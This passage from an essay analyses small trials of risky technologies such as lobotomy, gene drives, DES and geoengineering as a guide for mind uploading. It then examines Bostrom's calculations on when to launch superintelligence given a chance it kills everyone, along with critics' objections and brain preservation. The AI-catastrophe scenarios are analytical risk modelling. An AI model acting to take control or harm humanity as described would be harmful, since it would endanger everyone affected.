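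José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied many of the patients for the first trial, had already warned that they came back diminished, with a "degradation of personality", and refused to send any more. But Moniz judged his own results, and he was looking mainly for less anxiety and agitation. The overcrowded hospitals that took up the operation were too, and they counted a quiet patient as a success. When the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander later asked patients' families, one mother told him, "She is my daughter but yet a different person."

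The operation made matters worse by damaging patients' capacity for concern, so many of them didn't complain. Like the relatives in the dementia study, the families in Rylander's study seem to have minded the change in character most. A better trial would have asked patients and their families beforehand what they most feared losing, as the American study of deep brain stimulation did, and compared the patients with similar people who hadn't had the operation. Researchers made such comparisons only after thousands of lobotomies.

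Small trials of enhancement could easily repeat this mistake if they measured only the memory and speed that customers would be paying for.

### Gene drives, or when 1 per cent doesn't stay 1 per cent

In most animals, a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to wipe out or alter the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

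Suppose that the copying always works, that carrying the drive does an animal no harm, and that the animals mate at random. If q is the share of the population's chromosomes that carry the drive, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − q)²

If scientists release enough animals to bring the drive's frequency, q, to 1 per cent, it reaches 28 per cent after five generations, 92 per cent after eight and more than 99.99 per cent after ten. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. Real drives are less efficient and populations can evolve resistance, but a trial of a standard gene drive could still lead to full adoption without anyone deciding on it.

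The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped propose building gene drives with the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2014, later argued against using the self-spreading kind in conservation. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell compared making one to creating a new invasive species. Esvelt and his colleagues have designed a drive that stops spreading after a number of generations. It is split into a chain of parts, in which C helps B spread and B helps A spread. Nothing helps C, so it becomes rarer in each generation. B then becomes rarer too, and A stops spreading. Scientists could use this kind of drive to change one local population and see what happened.

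A 2016 report by the US National Academies recommended testing gene drives in stages, from the laboratory to cages and then to small field releases, with a decision at each stage about whether to continue. The research group Target Malaria started even more cautiously, releasing about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes with no gene drive in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. This gave the group practice in working with local people and tracking insects, though it couldn't learn much about what a drive would do.

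So a small trial is sometimes impossible until somebody has designed a version of the technology that stays small. This takes time, and people die of malaria in the meantime. The alternative is to decide for every country the mosquitoes might reach, whether or not its people agree. An upload could raise the same difficulty, because it would be software and might copy itself.

### What a small trial can't show

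Some effects appear only when nearly everyone takes part. One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can fully test this without deploying it. A small test could show how the first droplets form, but not what happens when more material is added to an existing cloud. The droplets then grow, and bigger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. Observing this requires a large cloud, which winds would spread around the world. The weather also varies so much that scientists would need about a decade of strong cooling to measure the effect on climate, and by then the spraying might have disrupted food production on a large scale.

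Volcanoes provide some evidence. Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Scientists can also test parts of the process. A Harvard group planned to release less than two kilograms of material from a balloon to study the chemistry, but gave up in 2024 after years of opposition. This evidence makes computer models more reliable, but it can't replace the decade of full-scale spraying, so at some point people would have to decide without a trial.

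Ordinary products can have the same problem. Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerator gas that damages the ozone layer. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* cites both as technologies that governments banned after wide adoption, and recommends more small-scale experiments while damage is still easy to limit. Such experiments might well have caught the lead poisoning, but a thousand refrigerators would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer, however long the trial lasted. *The politics of scaling* (Pfotenhauer, Laurent and colleagues, 2021) points out that the social effects of online platforms were also hard to foresee while the companies were small. Uber reached 900 cities in little more than a decade, too fast for many of them to deal with the results.

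Enhancement would have effects of this kind wherever people compete. A trial with a few lawyers, for example, would correctly show that implants benefited those who had them, but it wouldn't show that they would all be worse off once every rival had one too. To detect this, researchers would have to enhance everyone in a town or profession and compare it with an unenhanced one. That trial would be much bigger, and people who didn't want an implant would come under pressure to join.

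Small trials can also miss harms that take years to appear. From about 1940, American doctors gave millions of pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. A Chicago trial published in 1953 compared 840 women who took it with 806 who didn't and found that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. About one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed it. The Chicago women who took DES would have had roughly 400 daughters, so even if the researchers had followed them all for 20 years, they would have had only about a one in three chance of seeing a single case.

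Value drift could be just as slow. Someone who kept 99 per cent of their values each month would still have about 89 per cent of them after a year, and researchers running a one-year trial might mistake the loss for ordinary ageing. Longer trials would reveal more of the drift, but every extra year delays the benefits for everyone else.

Rivals who won't wait are another problem. Suppose the world has ten countries of equal size and that, if the technology is harmful, each country's use of it harms people everywhere equally. A country that adopts a harmful technology at once then causes ten units of harm for each of its users but suffers only one of them itself. If it cares only about its own people, it should wait only when p, the chance that the technology is good, is below one-half, whereas the world as a whole would do better to wait whenever p is below 10/11. When p is between 50 and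 91 per cent, every country would therefore adopt at once, even though each would expect to do better if they all waited. A treaty could solve this if the countries could check that the others were keeping to it, which would be much easier for aircraft spraying sulphur than for a clinic fitting implants.

If a technology harms only the country that adopts it, a rival that adopts it early is less of a problem and can even be useful. The United States learned of thalidomide's harms from countries that had already approved the drug, and lost very little by being late. A country that held back from brain implants could watch its neighbours for ten years and copy them if all went well. That would fail if a ten-year lead in thinking speed let the neighbours set the terms for everyone else to catch up.

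## What could a small trial of uploading show?

A small trial could show whether an upload remembers what the original person knew, acts as they did and gets on with the people they loved. It probably couldn't show whether the upload is conscious or is the same person, because a perfect copy of a brain would report that all was well either way. Researchers would learn most by starting long before the first full upload, while volunteers still had living brains and surgeons could still reverse some of what they had done. A cautious trial might have five stages:

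| Stage | What researchers measure | What counts as failure | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated animals | Whether the emulation knows what that animal had learned, and can learn more | Lost memories, odd behaviour, signs of distress | They can stop the program, but the animal is dead |
| Reversible prosthesis | What a patient can do and feel while a chip stands in for a brain region | The patient does no better with the chip, or notices something missing | Mostly, by letting the region work again |
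| Replacement of a small region | Memory, character and relatives' opinions over several years | A lasting loss that the patient or family minds | No, removing the chip leaves a hole |
| One artificial hemisphere | Whether both halves of the visual field form one scene | Half the scene is missing, or the two halves act separately | Partly, but the cut fibres stay cut |
| Full upload of people near death | Private memories, character, relationships, later regret | Invented memories, a changed character, a wish to stop | No |

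### Animals first

Sandberg expects researchers to begin with animals whose nervous systems are simple and well mapped, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move on to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. Mice would allow a much better test of memory. Researchers could teach a mouse a maze with ten left-or-right turns, scan its brain and put the emulation in a simulated copy of the maze. An untrained mouse would get every turn right by luck about once in 1,000 tries, so if the emulation did so on its first try, the scan almost certainly captured the memory. The researchers could then teach it a second maze to see whether it learned as fast as a living mouse and still remembered the first maze a month later.

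In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he would assume that an emulation might have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. He argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse is just as cruel (quoted in Live Science, *Uploading the Mind*). He also suggests virtual painkillers, which could in principle block pain completely and without side effects.

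In a trial that emulates a mouse, the early failed emulations are the most likely to suffer. An emulation with slightly wrong settings might have constant seizures or something like panic, and engineers might need thousands of runs to find the right settings. If all the runs were based on one mouse, a regulator who counted laboratory animals in the usual way would record only one animal. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the problem of how to judge the size of such suffering, or even count the systems at risk of it.

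The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that might create artificial experience. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) says he fears a "suffering explosion" and adds that we can't reliably assess or relieve such experiences. This is a strong reason to limit the number of runs and stop any that show distress, but a weaker reason to ban a few closely watched ones. Researchers can read every part of an emulation's state, which they can't do with a living mouse, so they could look for patterns of activity that accompany pain in real brains.

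### Replacing one region at a time

Susan Schneider, who doubts that anyone would survive uploading, proposed a test of whether chips can support consciousness. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, doctors temporarily suppress one region of a person's brain while a chip takes over that region's function, and the person examines their own experience. If they report that part of it has disappeared, the doctors stop. If nothing has changed, the doctors move on to another region, until chips have replaced the whole brain.

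To test the first step fairly, researchers could compare three conditions without telling the patient which one they were in: the region working normally, the region suppressed with the chip on, and the region suppressed with the chip off. The chip-off condition would show what the patient loses without the region, and whether they notice. If they couldn't see the left half of a page with the chip off but could read it with the chip on, the chip would clearly be restoring some of what they had lost.

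Permanent replacement could start with people who will lose the tissue anyway, such as epilepsy patients who need the source of their seizures surgically removed. Engineers are nowhere near ready for this. A cubic centimetre of cortex contains roughly 16 million neurons, judging by a mapped human sample, while Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Early failures wouldn't prove much about silicon. Schneider accepts that a chip might fail because of an engineering mistake, and that only a long run of failures would suggest that the material was to blame.

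Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test has an "audience problem", because people who already believe that silicon can be conscious don't need it and people who doubt this shouldn't trust it. Schneider distrusts claims of consciousness from a person whose brain is all silicon, but trusts the same person's reports when only part of the brain is silicon. Schwitzgebel's objection to Chalmers applies to those reports too, because chips that sent the usual signals would lead the person to report the usual experience, whether or not they had it. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't solve this, because people sometimes make a mistake more easily when they are led to it gradually.

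They still see a use for the chip test, which might expose a chip that produced the right behaviour in the wrong way, for instance by passing signals in one direction where the brain has loops. That would matter to someone who accepts integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another.

Schneider and Edwin Turner also designed a test for consciousness in AI systems. Developers would keep an AI from learning what people say about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as life after death or two people swapping bodies. If it understood them easily, it would probably have some experience of its own to draw on. Researchers couldn't use this test on an upload, because it would remember what the original person had learned about consciousness.

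### Losses that no test could find

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide biological theories of consciousness much as Schwitzgebel does. Some theories hold that living cells process information in ways that chips can't. If they are right, a staged trial would show it, because the chips would fail at something researchers could measure. Other theories hold that chips could do all the same processing and still feel nothing. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could show this, because every experiment on consciousness ultimately depends on what people report or do.

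In one example, a blind patient saw simple shapes when researchers stimulated electrodes in the patient's visual cortex. The example is a weaker challenge than it seems to the view that the material itself matters, because the electrodes stimulated living cortex, so someone who holds that view could still believe the patient. If a chip replaced the cortex, that person might have to doubt that the patient really saw anything.

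Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that a view nobody can test is scientifically inert, though they accept that it could be true. That is a sensible standard for scientists choosing what to study, but a danger that experiments can't detect is no smaller for the patient.

A trial's value here depends on whether losing experience would ever lead a patient to complain. Suppose you think there is an even chance that chips preserve experience. If they don't, and each patient would then have a 10 per cent chance of noticing and saying so, 20 contented patients should raise your confidence to about 89 per cent (1/(1 + 0.9²⁰)). If patients would never notice, the trial's chance of detecting this harm, in the terms of the earlier worked example, would be zero, and even a million contented patients should leave you at 50 per cent.

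Restoring the living region and asking the patient to look back wouldn't help. Their memories of that period would depend on the signals the chip had sent, so they would remember seeing or feeling normally.

### Joining a machine to half a brain

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe thinks we could check more directly by connecting an artificial brain to our own and "seeing for ourselves" (*Creating Conscious Machines*, 2024). Each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. When surgeons cut the fibres between the halves to treat severe epilepsy, each half seems to have its own stream of consciousness afterwards. Watanabe's test, described in OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), would replace one half with a machine. If the person still saw a single, complete scene, Watanabe would conclude that the machine was conscious and that its experience had joined that of the living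 half.

This seems better than the chip test because it doesn't rely on a machine's report. If the right hemisphere were artificial, the person would normally describe the scene using the living left hemisphere. But the conclusion depends on Watanabe's stated assumption that each half of a normal brain produces its own share of visual experience. If the living half could build the whole scene from the signals it received, we would learn nothing about the machine from a complete scene. Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection also still applies, because the living half might receive the right signals and report a complete scene without experiencing all of it.

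A bad result would be more informative. If the machine guided the person's hand to objects on the left while the person insisted that the left side was missing, something would clearly have gone wrong. It would also mean that the machine wasn't a perfect copy, because a perfect copy would have sent the living half the signals it needed to report a complete scene.

Watanabe would also use the connection for uploading. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes the plan. Engineers first build a general-purpose artificial brain from scans of dead people's brains and train it, perhaps on a lifetime's worth of video. Surgeons then cut the three bundles of fibres between the patient's hemispheres and insert a two-sided sheet of electrodes, coated with living tissue so that the cut fibres grow onto it. This gives each living hemisphere an artificial partner, which learns memories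 as the living one recalls them. When the patient's brain dies, the artificial hemispheres keep working, and engineers join them together.

All of this is still theoretical. The largest bundle alone contains about 200 million fibres, and the sheet would have to exchange signals with all the fibres needed to join the two streams of consciousness. If the test failed, surgeons could disconnect the machine, but the patient would be left with a divided brain. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* notes that patients who have had a similar operation for epilepsy often keep their memories and personality. The harm might therefore be tolerable for someone who needed the operation anyway.

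Success would raise a different problem. If the artificial brain proved to be conscious, it was probably conscious before anyone joined it to a patient. Under Sandberg's principle, it would already have deserved protection then, yet the plan is to fill it with another person's memories.

The plan also wouldn't settle whether the patient survives. Practical Ethics points out that it could end with three conscious beings: the two living halves and the reunited artificial brain. It compares this to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, where there is no clear answer to whether the embryo survived.

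### Uploading the first volunteers

People close to death would have the least to lose from a destructive scan, but their results would be harder to interpret. Many would have had small strokes or early dementia, so researchers might not know whether a fault in the upload came from the disease or the scan. Researchers could at least check samples of the preserved tissue first. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 21 practitioners of brain and body preservation which measurements would convince them that most long-term memories had survived, 17 chose the ability to trace the connections between neurons. The other four said that none of the options would.

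Memory would be the easiest thing to test in an upload. Before the scan, a volunteer could answer several hundred private questions, such as what their first bedroom looked like, and seal the answers. Some questions should be about things that never happened, to catch a program that makes up answers. The volunteer should answer all the questions twice, a few weeks apart, because nobody's memory is perfectly consistent. If the two sets of answers matched 90 per cent of the time, researchers should expect about the same from the upload.

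To test whether character survives, researchers could follow the study of deep brain stimulation in which patients named in advance the traits they most feared losing. Relatives could then spend time with the upload and judge whether it still had those traits, though this might be difficult if it ran slowly. At the speed of the largest simulation so far, about two minutes for each simulated second, a ten-minute conversation would take 20 hours. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can interact properly with people outside.

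The first trials would be very small. With 20 uploads, researchers would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affected one in ten. At the running costs estimated earlier, the computers for those 20 would cost $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion a year. The researchers would have to keep the uploads running for years, because regret and slow changes in character might not appear in the first few months.

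If an upload passed every test, its family would have good evidence that it was kind, remembered them and wanted to see them. But the tests would give them no evidence about whether the person they had lost was still alive, because a new person with the same memories would also pass and would sincerely claim to be the original.

### Would the trial stay small?

An upload would multiply only if somebody copied it and paid to run the copies. Running them would be difficult at first, because each would need thousands of AI chips. Stealing the file would be easier. By the earlier estimate, it would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on 44 to 87 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A 10-gigabit internet connection could copy it in 12 to 24 days.

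The expense of running an upload protects it from thieves only for a while. If the price of computing halved every two years, a mind that cost $100 million a year to run would cost about $3 million a year after ten years and $100,000 after twenty, and a file stolen during the trial would still work.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered whether researchers should publish their emulation technology. They concluded that openness would make the technology safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they couldn't. They tentatively favoured openness. A trial could share its software and still keep every volunteer's scan secret.

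A drug trial can end when patients stop taking the drug, but an uploading trial would be fully over only when nobody held any copy of the volunteers' uploaded files. Deleting those files might mean killing the volunteers.

### Who could stop it?

A volunteer's consent to being scanned covers the upload only if the two are the same person. The trial can't settle whether they are, so researchers would have to ask for consent again as soon as the upload could answer, and keep asking. The upload would need several ways to stop, such as a pause, long-term storage or deletion. An upload in distress might want a pause first, because deletion is permanent if no other copy exists.

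Researchers would be strongly tempted to copy volunteers, because they could start two copies from one file, upgrade one and leave the other alone, and so get a better comparison than any human trial has had. But each copy would be a separate person, or at least have a separate future, and would remember volunteering for a single scan. BioEdge raises the question of whether deleting an emulated animal is death if identical copies remain, and whether repeatedly deleting copies respects their dignity. A volunteer could forbid copying in advance, but somebody would have to enforce this.

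The people who control the computers would have extraordinary power over an upload. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change the upload, or copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski compares this dependence to a small child's, though an upload's might last its whole life. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a person, on condition that Balthasar controls a device in that person's body that can alter their mood and intelligence or kill them. Chomanski thinks Balthasar could accept if everyone were perfectly just, but that accepting would be wrong in a world of cruel people. Real people are somewhere in between, so he thinks the answer depends on what institutions would stop people like Balthasar from abusing their power.

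On the definition Chomanski uses, you are vulnerable to someone if you need something that only they can provide and they are free to withhold it. An upload would therefore be safer if several independent companies could run it and it could move between them. Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single central one for this kind of reason.

Storing copies of an upload with several hosts would also make it harder to keep the trial small. If each host had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the file each year, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 18 per cent with one host and 64 per cent with five. Encryption could reduce the risk, since backup hosts could store the file without being able to read it. An independent trustee could hold the key and release it if the main host failed or mistreated the upload.

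### Could the research itself be harmful?

Some people who worry about superhuman AI argue that emulation research does harm long before any human trial. To emulate a whole brain, scientists have to discover how neurons compute and learn, and AI companies could use each discovery to build more powerful systems that have no human values. A complete emulation might be very useful, because it would be an intelligent mind that started with human values. But most ambitious projects don't finish, and one that stopped halfway would have helped the AI companies without producing an emulation.

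Critics also worry about researchers using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. This might make a brain model more capable but no more human. The model might behave like a person for half a minute, then gradually become something else as its artificial learning rules take over.

So far AI has gained little from this kind of research. The original idea of a neural network came from the brain, but most of the methods behind current AI systems came from engineering and mathematics. One estimate is based on the assumptions that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress and that an extra $100 million for emulation would equal about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. On those assumptions, the money would bring powerful AI forward by about 0.2 per cent of a year, or less than a day. Even if both figures were 10 per cent, it would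 be under four days.

That is reassuring about current spending, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who worry most about a project that comes close to succeeding. One company, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. If AI progress stalled and the missing idea turned out to be in the brain, a single discovery could matter far more than an average suggests.

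The worry is weaker, though, if superhuman AI comes decades before human emulation, as now seems likely, because the most revealing brain research would then come too late to speed up AI much. Until then, researchers could concentrate on mapping the brain's wiring, which even some critics think may do more good than harm, and leave the learning rules until later. A model without those rules would be of little use to AI companies, which already have systems that can hold a short conversation, or to a dying volunteer, because it couldn't form new memories.

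## What does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or more than 60 million a year. If a technology could prevent these deaths, delaying it ten years for a trial would let more than 600 million people die. This is the most serious objection to trying uploading or life extension on a small scale first. In the earlier worked example, people outside the trial lost only one period's benefit by waiting, but someone who dies while waiting loses the benefit of every later period too.

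About 60 million people die each year. Delaying uploading by a year would add that many deaths only if the technology works and would reach everyone. If it has an even chance of working and would eventually reach a fifth of the people who would otherwise die, a year's delay would add about six million deaths on average. That holds even if uploading spreads slowly, because a late start postpones every later stage.

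But a trial doesn't always postpone the later stages. By the earlier estimates, scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 advanced microscopes, so scanning the brains of everyone who dies on a single day would take about 2.7 billion. Most people would have to wait for factories to build the equipment, and a trial could run in the meantime. The objection is much stronger against a long trial of a cheap pill that slowed ageing, since manufacturers could supply it to everyone almost at once.

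### A 97 per cent chance of disaster

Bostrom works out the deaths argument in detail in his February 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), though he mentions uploading only in passing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, so refusing the operation isn't safe either.

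His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. After a good launch, people can expect 1,400 more years instead of 40, the figures given earlier. If the launch goes badly, which happens with probability x, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

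Going to the 97 per cent limit would mean accepting almost certain death for a 3 per cent chance of a very long life. Hardly anyone would do that, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. He has also said that the formula shows only that taking such a risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable.

He then drops the assumption that every year of life is worth the same. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists model this by discounting, which means counting each later year for a little less. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as this one. The 1,400 years then count for only about 33 and the 40 years for about 18. People may also value extra years less when they already expect many, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Putting his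 assumptions into the simple choice between launching now and never launching gives these limits:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 44% |
| Also, life after a good launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Also, extra years are worth less the more you have | 61% |

The famous figure therefore depends heavily on valuing the 1,400th year of life as much as the next one. But even the lower limits are far above any risk a regulator would allow in a medicine.

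### When to stop waiting

People could also launch later, once research had made it safer. Bostrom assumes that a launch now has probability p₀ of killing everyone and that research lowers this at a steady rate r. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, and after a good launch they die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

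p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, while about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. At a risk of 50 per cent, another year of research lowers the risk by five percentage points, which outweighs the year's deaths, so it is worth waiting. At a risk of 19 per cent, another year lowers it by only about two points. The year's deaths cancel that gain, so waiting no longer helps.

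| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when progress is very fast, because waiting achieves a lot quickly. Discounting usually lengthens the wait. With 10 per cent progress and a starting risk of 50 per cent, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9 years to 11.

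These waits are too short because they assume that a constant 2.5 per cent of people die each year. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die each year, more than three times the real number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people are young, so most of their deaths will come late. With the actual rate of about 0.76 per cent, the wait in the 50 per cent example grows from 9 years to about 20. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will get older in the meantime, but the correction still roughly doubles the answer.

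A death rate for the whole population also doesn't show who is dying. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for a safer one. Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom points out that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. One could object that a person who has lived 70 good years has had a full life, so the young should come first. That would favour waiting, because an early disaster would take far more from a child than from an 80-year-old. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove.

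Trials can gradually reduce the risk that an upload loses its memories, but they probably can't reduce the doubt about whether the upload is conscious and is still the same person. If so, r in these formulas is zero for that part of the risk, and waiting for an answer only uses up time. People who doubt that uploading would preserve them might reasonably refuse it for good, but they would have no reason to ask for ten more years of trials to settle the doubt.

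### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a superintelligent system from any pause before people use it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help. In one example, they remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent or less after that.

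If the system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone when it is finished, the best pause in this example is about 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26 per cent. Waiting longer would reduce the risk too little to make up for the people who would die in the meantime. If the system would otherwise take another five years but could be built immediately, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, because a year of research on the finished system is worth more than a year of research without it.

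One analysis compares a pause of fixed length with one that includes a test, which a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk. Across eight scenarios, testing lengthened the average wait in four and shortened it in four, and it improved the expected outcome in all eight. When a system kept passing, people could launch it sooner than they would have dared to without a test.

The same reasoning supports trials of uploading more than it supports delaying them. Nobody can study an upload's regrets until an upload exists, so it would make more sense to run the first careful trial soon and wait longer before offering uploading to everyone.

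A pause could go wrong by driving the work to less careful countries, for example, or by becoming permanent. Bostrom compares a pause that becomes permanent to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if everyone acted rationally. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so at each review they might sensibly prefer to wait a little longer, and by the next review other healthy people would have replaced them. A trial of uploading should therefore have an end date and a criterion for success, both fixed before it starts.

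### Gambling with other people's lives

Many readers objected to Bostrom's paper because its calculations count only people alive now. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, found this especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. A reader on LessWrong argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that we would probably not be here if they had.

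How bad it is to wait depends greatly on whose interests count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept much more. Bostrom replied to his critics that he doesn't think only the interests of living people matter, but wanted to work out what those interests imply as one part of a more complicated view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but almost any politician would still regard the end of humanity as much worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

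Even people now alive care about more than how long they live. Haggstrom thinks most ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Others on the forum mentioned wanting their children to have happy lives, or wanting to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. That works if children and parents risk losing only years of life. It leaves out the wish for one's family, language or country to continue, which a disaster would prevent and ordinary deaths do not.

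The calculations also treat death as the worst possible outcome. A commenter pointed out that AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. An upload could likewise end up with an owner who mistreated it. If half of all failures led to long lives as bad as successful ones would be good, the 97 per cent limit would fall to 65 per cent. If all failures did, it would fall to 49 per cent.

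Haggstrom's most important objection is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be unreasonable, but thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority agrees. He also worries that company leaders will use the paper to justify rushing, while anyone who defends it can say it merely explores one point of view. The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its comparison with surgery makes hurrying sound like the patient's own decision, when a few companies would be operating on billions of people who hadn't agreed.

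The surgery comparison fits uploading much better. A failed scan kills only the person who chose it. Uploads affect other people once they multiply, compete for work or change what a society values, and a volunteer can't consent to those effects on everyone else's behalf. So even if a dying person has a strong claim to try uploading, that doesn't justify releasing it to a whole society before the trial is over.

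### Longer lives as a reason to wait

Waiting would do less harm if fewer people died in the meantime. Bostrom imagines that doctors become confident they can cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. People could then delay launching superintelligence for 50 years of safety research and face about the same risk of dying as they now face in 9.5 years (5 + 0.1 × 45).

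In another calculation, the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year just as the AI system is ready. If that system starts with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, the best pause lengthens from about 6 years to 18 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and to 34 years at 1.5 per cent. The best pause is always finite, as long as people expect life after a good launch to be much better and care somewhat less about the distant future.

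Life extension is an especially good substitute for uploading. It would save much the same people, at least from old age, and nobody doubts that a person with a repaired heart is conscious and still the same person. If treatments could keep people healthy for another 50 years, a healthy 60-year-old would have hardly any reason to risk an early scan. But nobody has such treatments, and Bostrom notes that progress has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which to him is another reason for any pause to come late. New medicines would still have to go through long trials and reach billions of people, so he doesn't expect a quick fall in deaths.

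A few extra years would also help less than they seem to. A drug that cut the yearly death rate by a tenth would save about six million lives a year, but it would lengthen the best wait in the earlier 50 per cent example by only about a year.

### Can preserved brains buy time?

In August 2026, a researcher who had helped survey neuroscientists about brain preservation proposed preservation as an alternative to rushing AI. People who would otherwise die in the next few years could have their brains preserved, and society could take as long as it needed to develop AI. The argument is aimed at people who expect superintelligence to master biology. If AI will soon be able to reverse ageing, it seems odd to be sure it could never restore someone whose brain is in good condition. The researcher thinks uploading a well-preserved brain would be considerably easier than making an old body young again.

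That might be true as engineering, but rejuvenation and uploading aren't equally good results. Someone whose body becomes young again has survived by anyone's standards, while many philosophers would say that an uploaded person had died. For them, preservation is only a limited fallback that depends on whether future doctors can repair the original brain.

Preservation can be added to Bostrom's simplest timing model. Suppose that everyone who dies is preserved, that each has the same chance of revival after a successful launch, and that a failed launch destroys the preserved along with the living. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of it a year, the best waits are:

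| Chance that preservation works | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 years |
| 16% | 11 years |
| 50% | 17 years |
| 90% | 41 years |

Good preservation would therefore be a strong reason to wait. But the 16 per cent row, based on the chance worked out earlier for someone with even odds of good preservation and of safe storage, adds only about two years to the best wait. That figure also assumes that everyone takes part. If only one person in a hundred did, the average chance would be 0.16 per cent, and the best wait would hardly change.

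Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, and have for decades, yet almost nobody uses them. He sees formidable social obstacles. People who woke up in another century would have lost their jobs, friends and familiar surroundings, which makes preservation less attractive even if it works. More demonstrations could change some minds. Researchers in the field expect someone to read a memory from a preserved brain within five years, and a clear success would raise the odds for everyone. More funding could also help, since the field is tiny compared with the AI industry.

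Storage is another weak point, although it may be easier to fix. Nectome, the company Altman signed up with, preserves brains with aldehydes. These brains could reportedly keep at Arctic permafrost temperatures, so they would survive a long power cut or the company's failure. Nectome is also prepared to cremate clients if the world changes in ways they have said they fear, such as a hostile AI gaining access to their remains. That would protect them from some fates worse than death, as long as somebody was still there to carry out the instruction.

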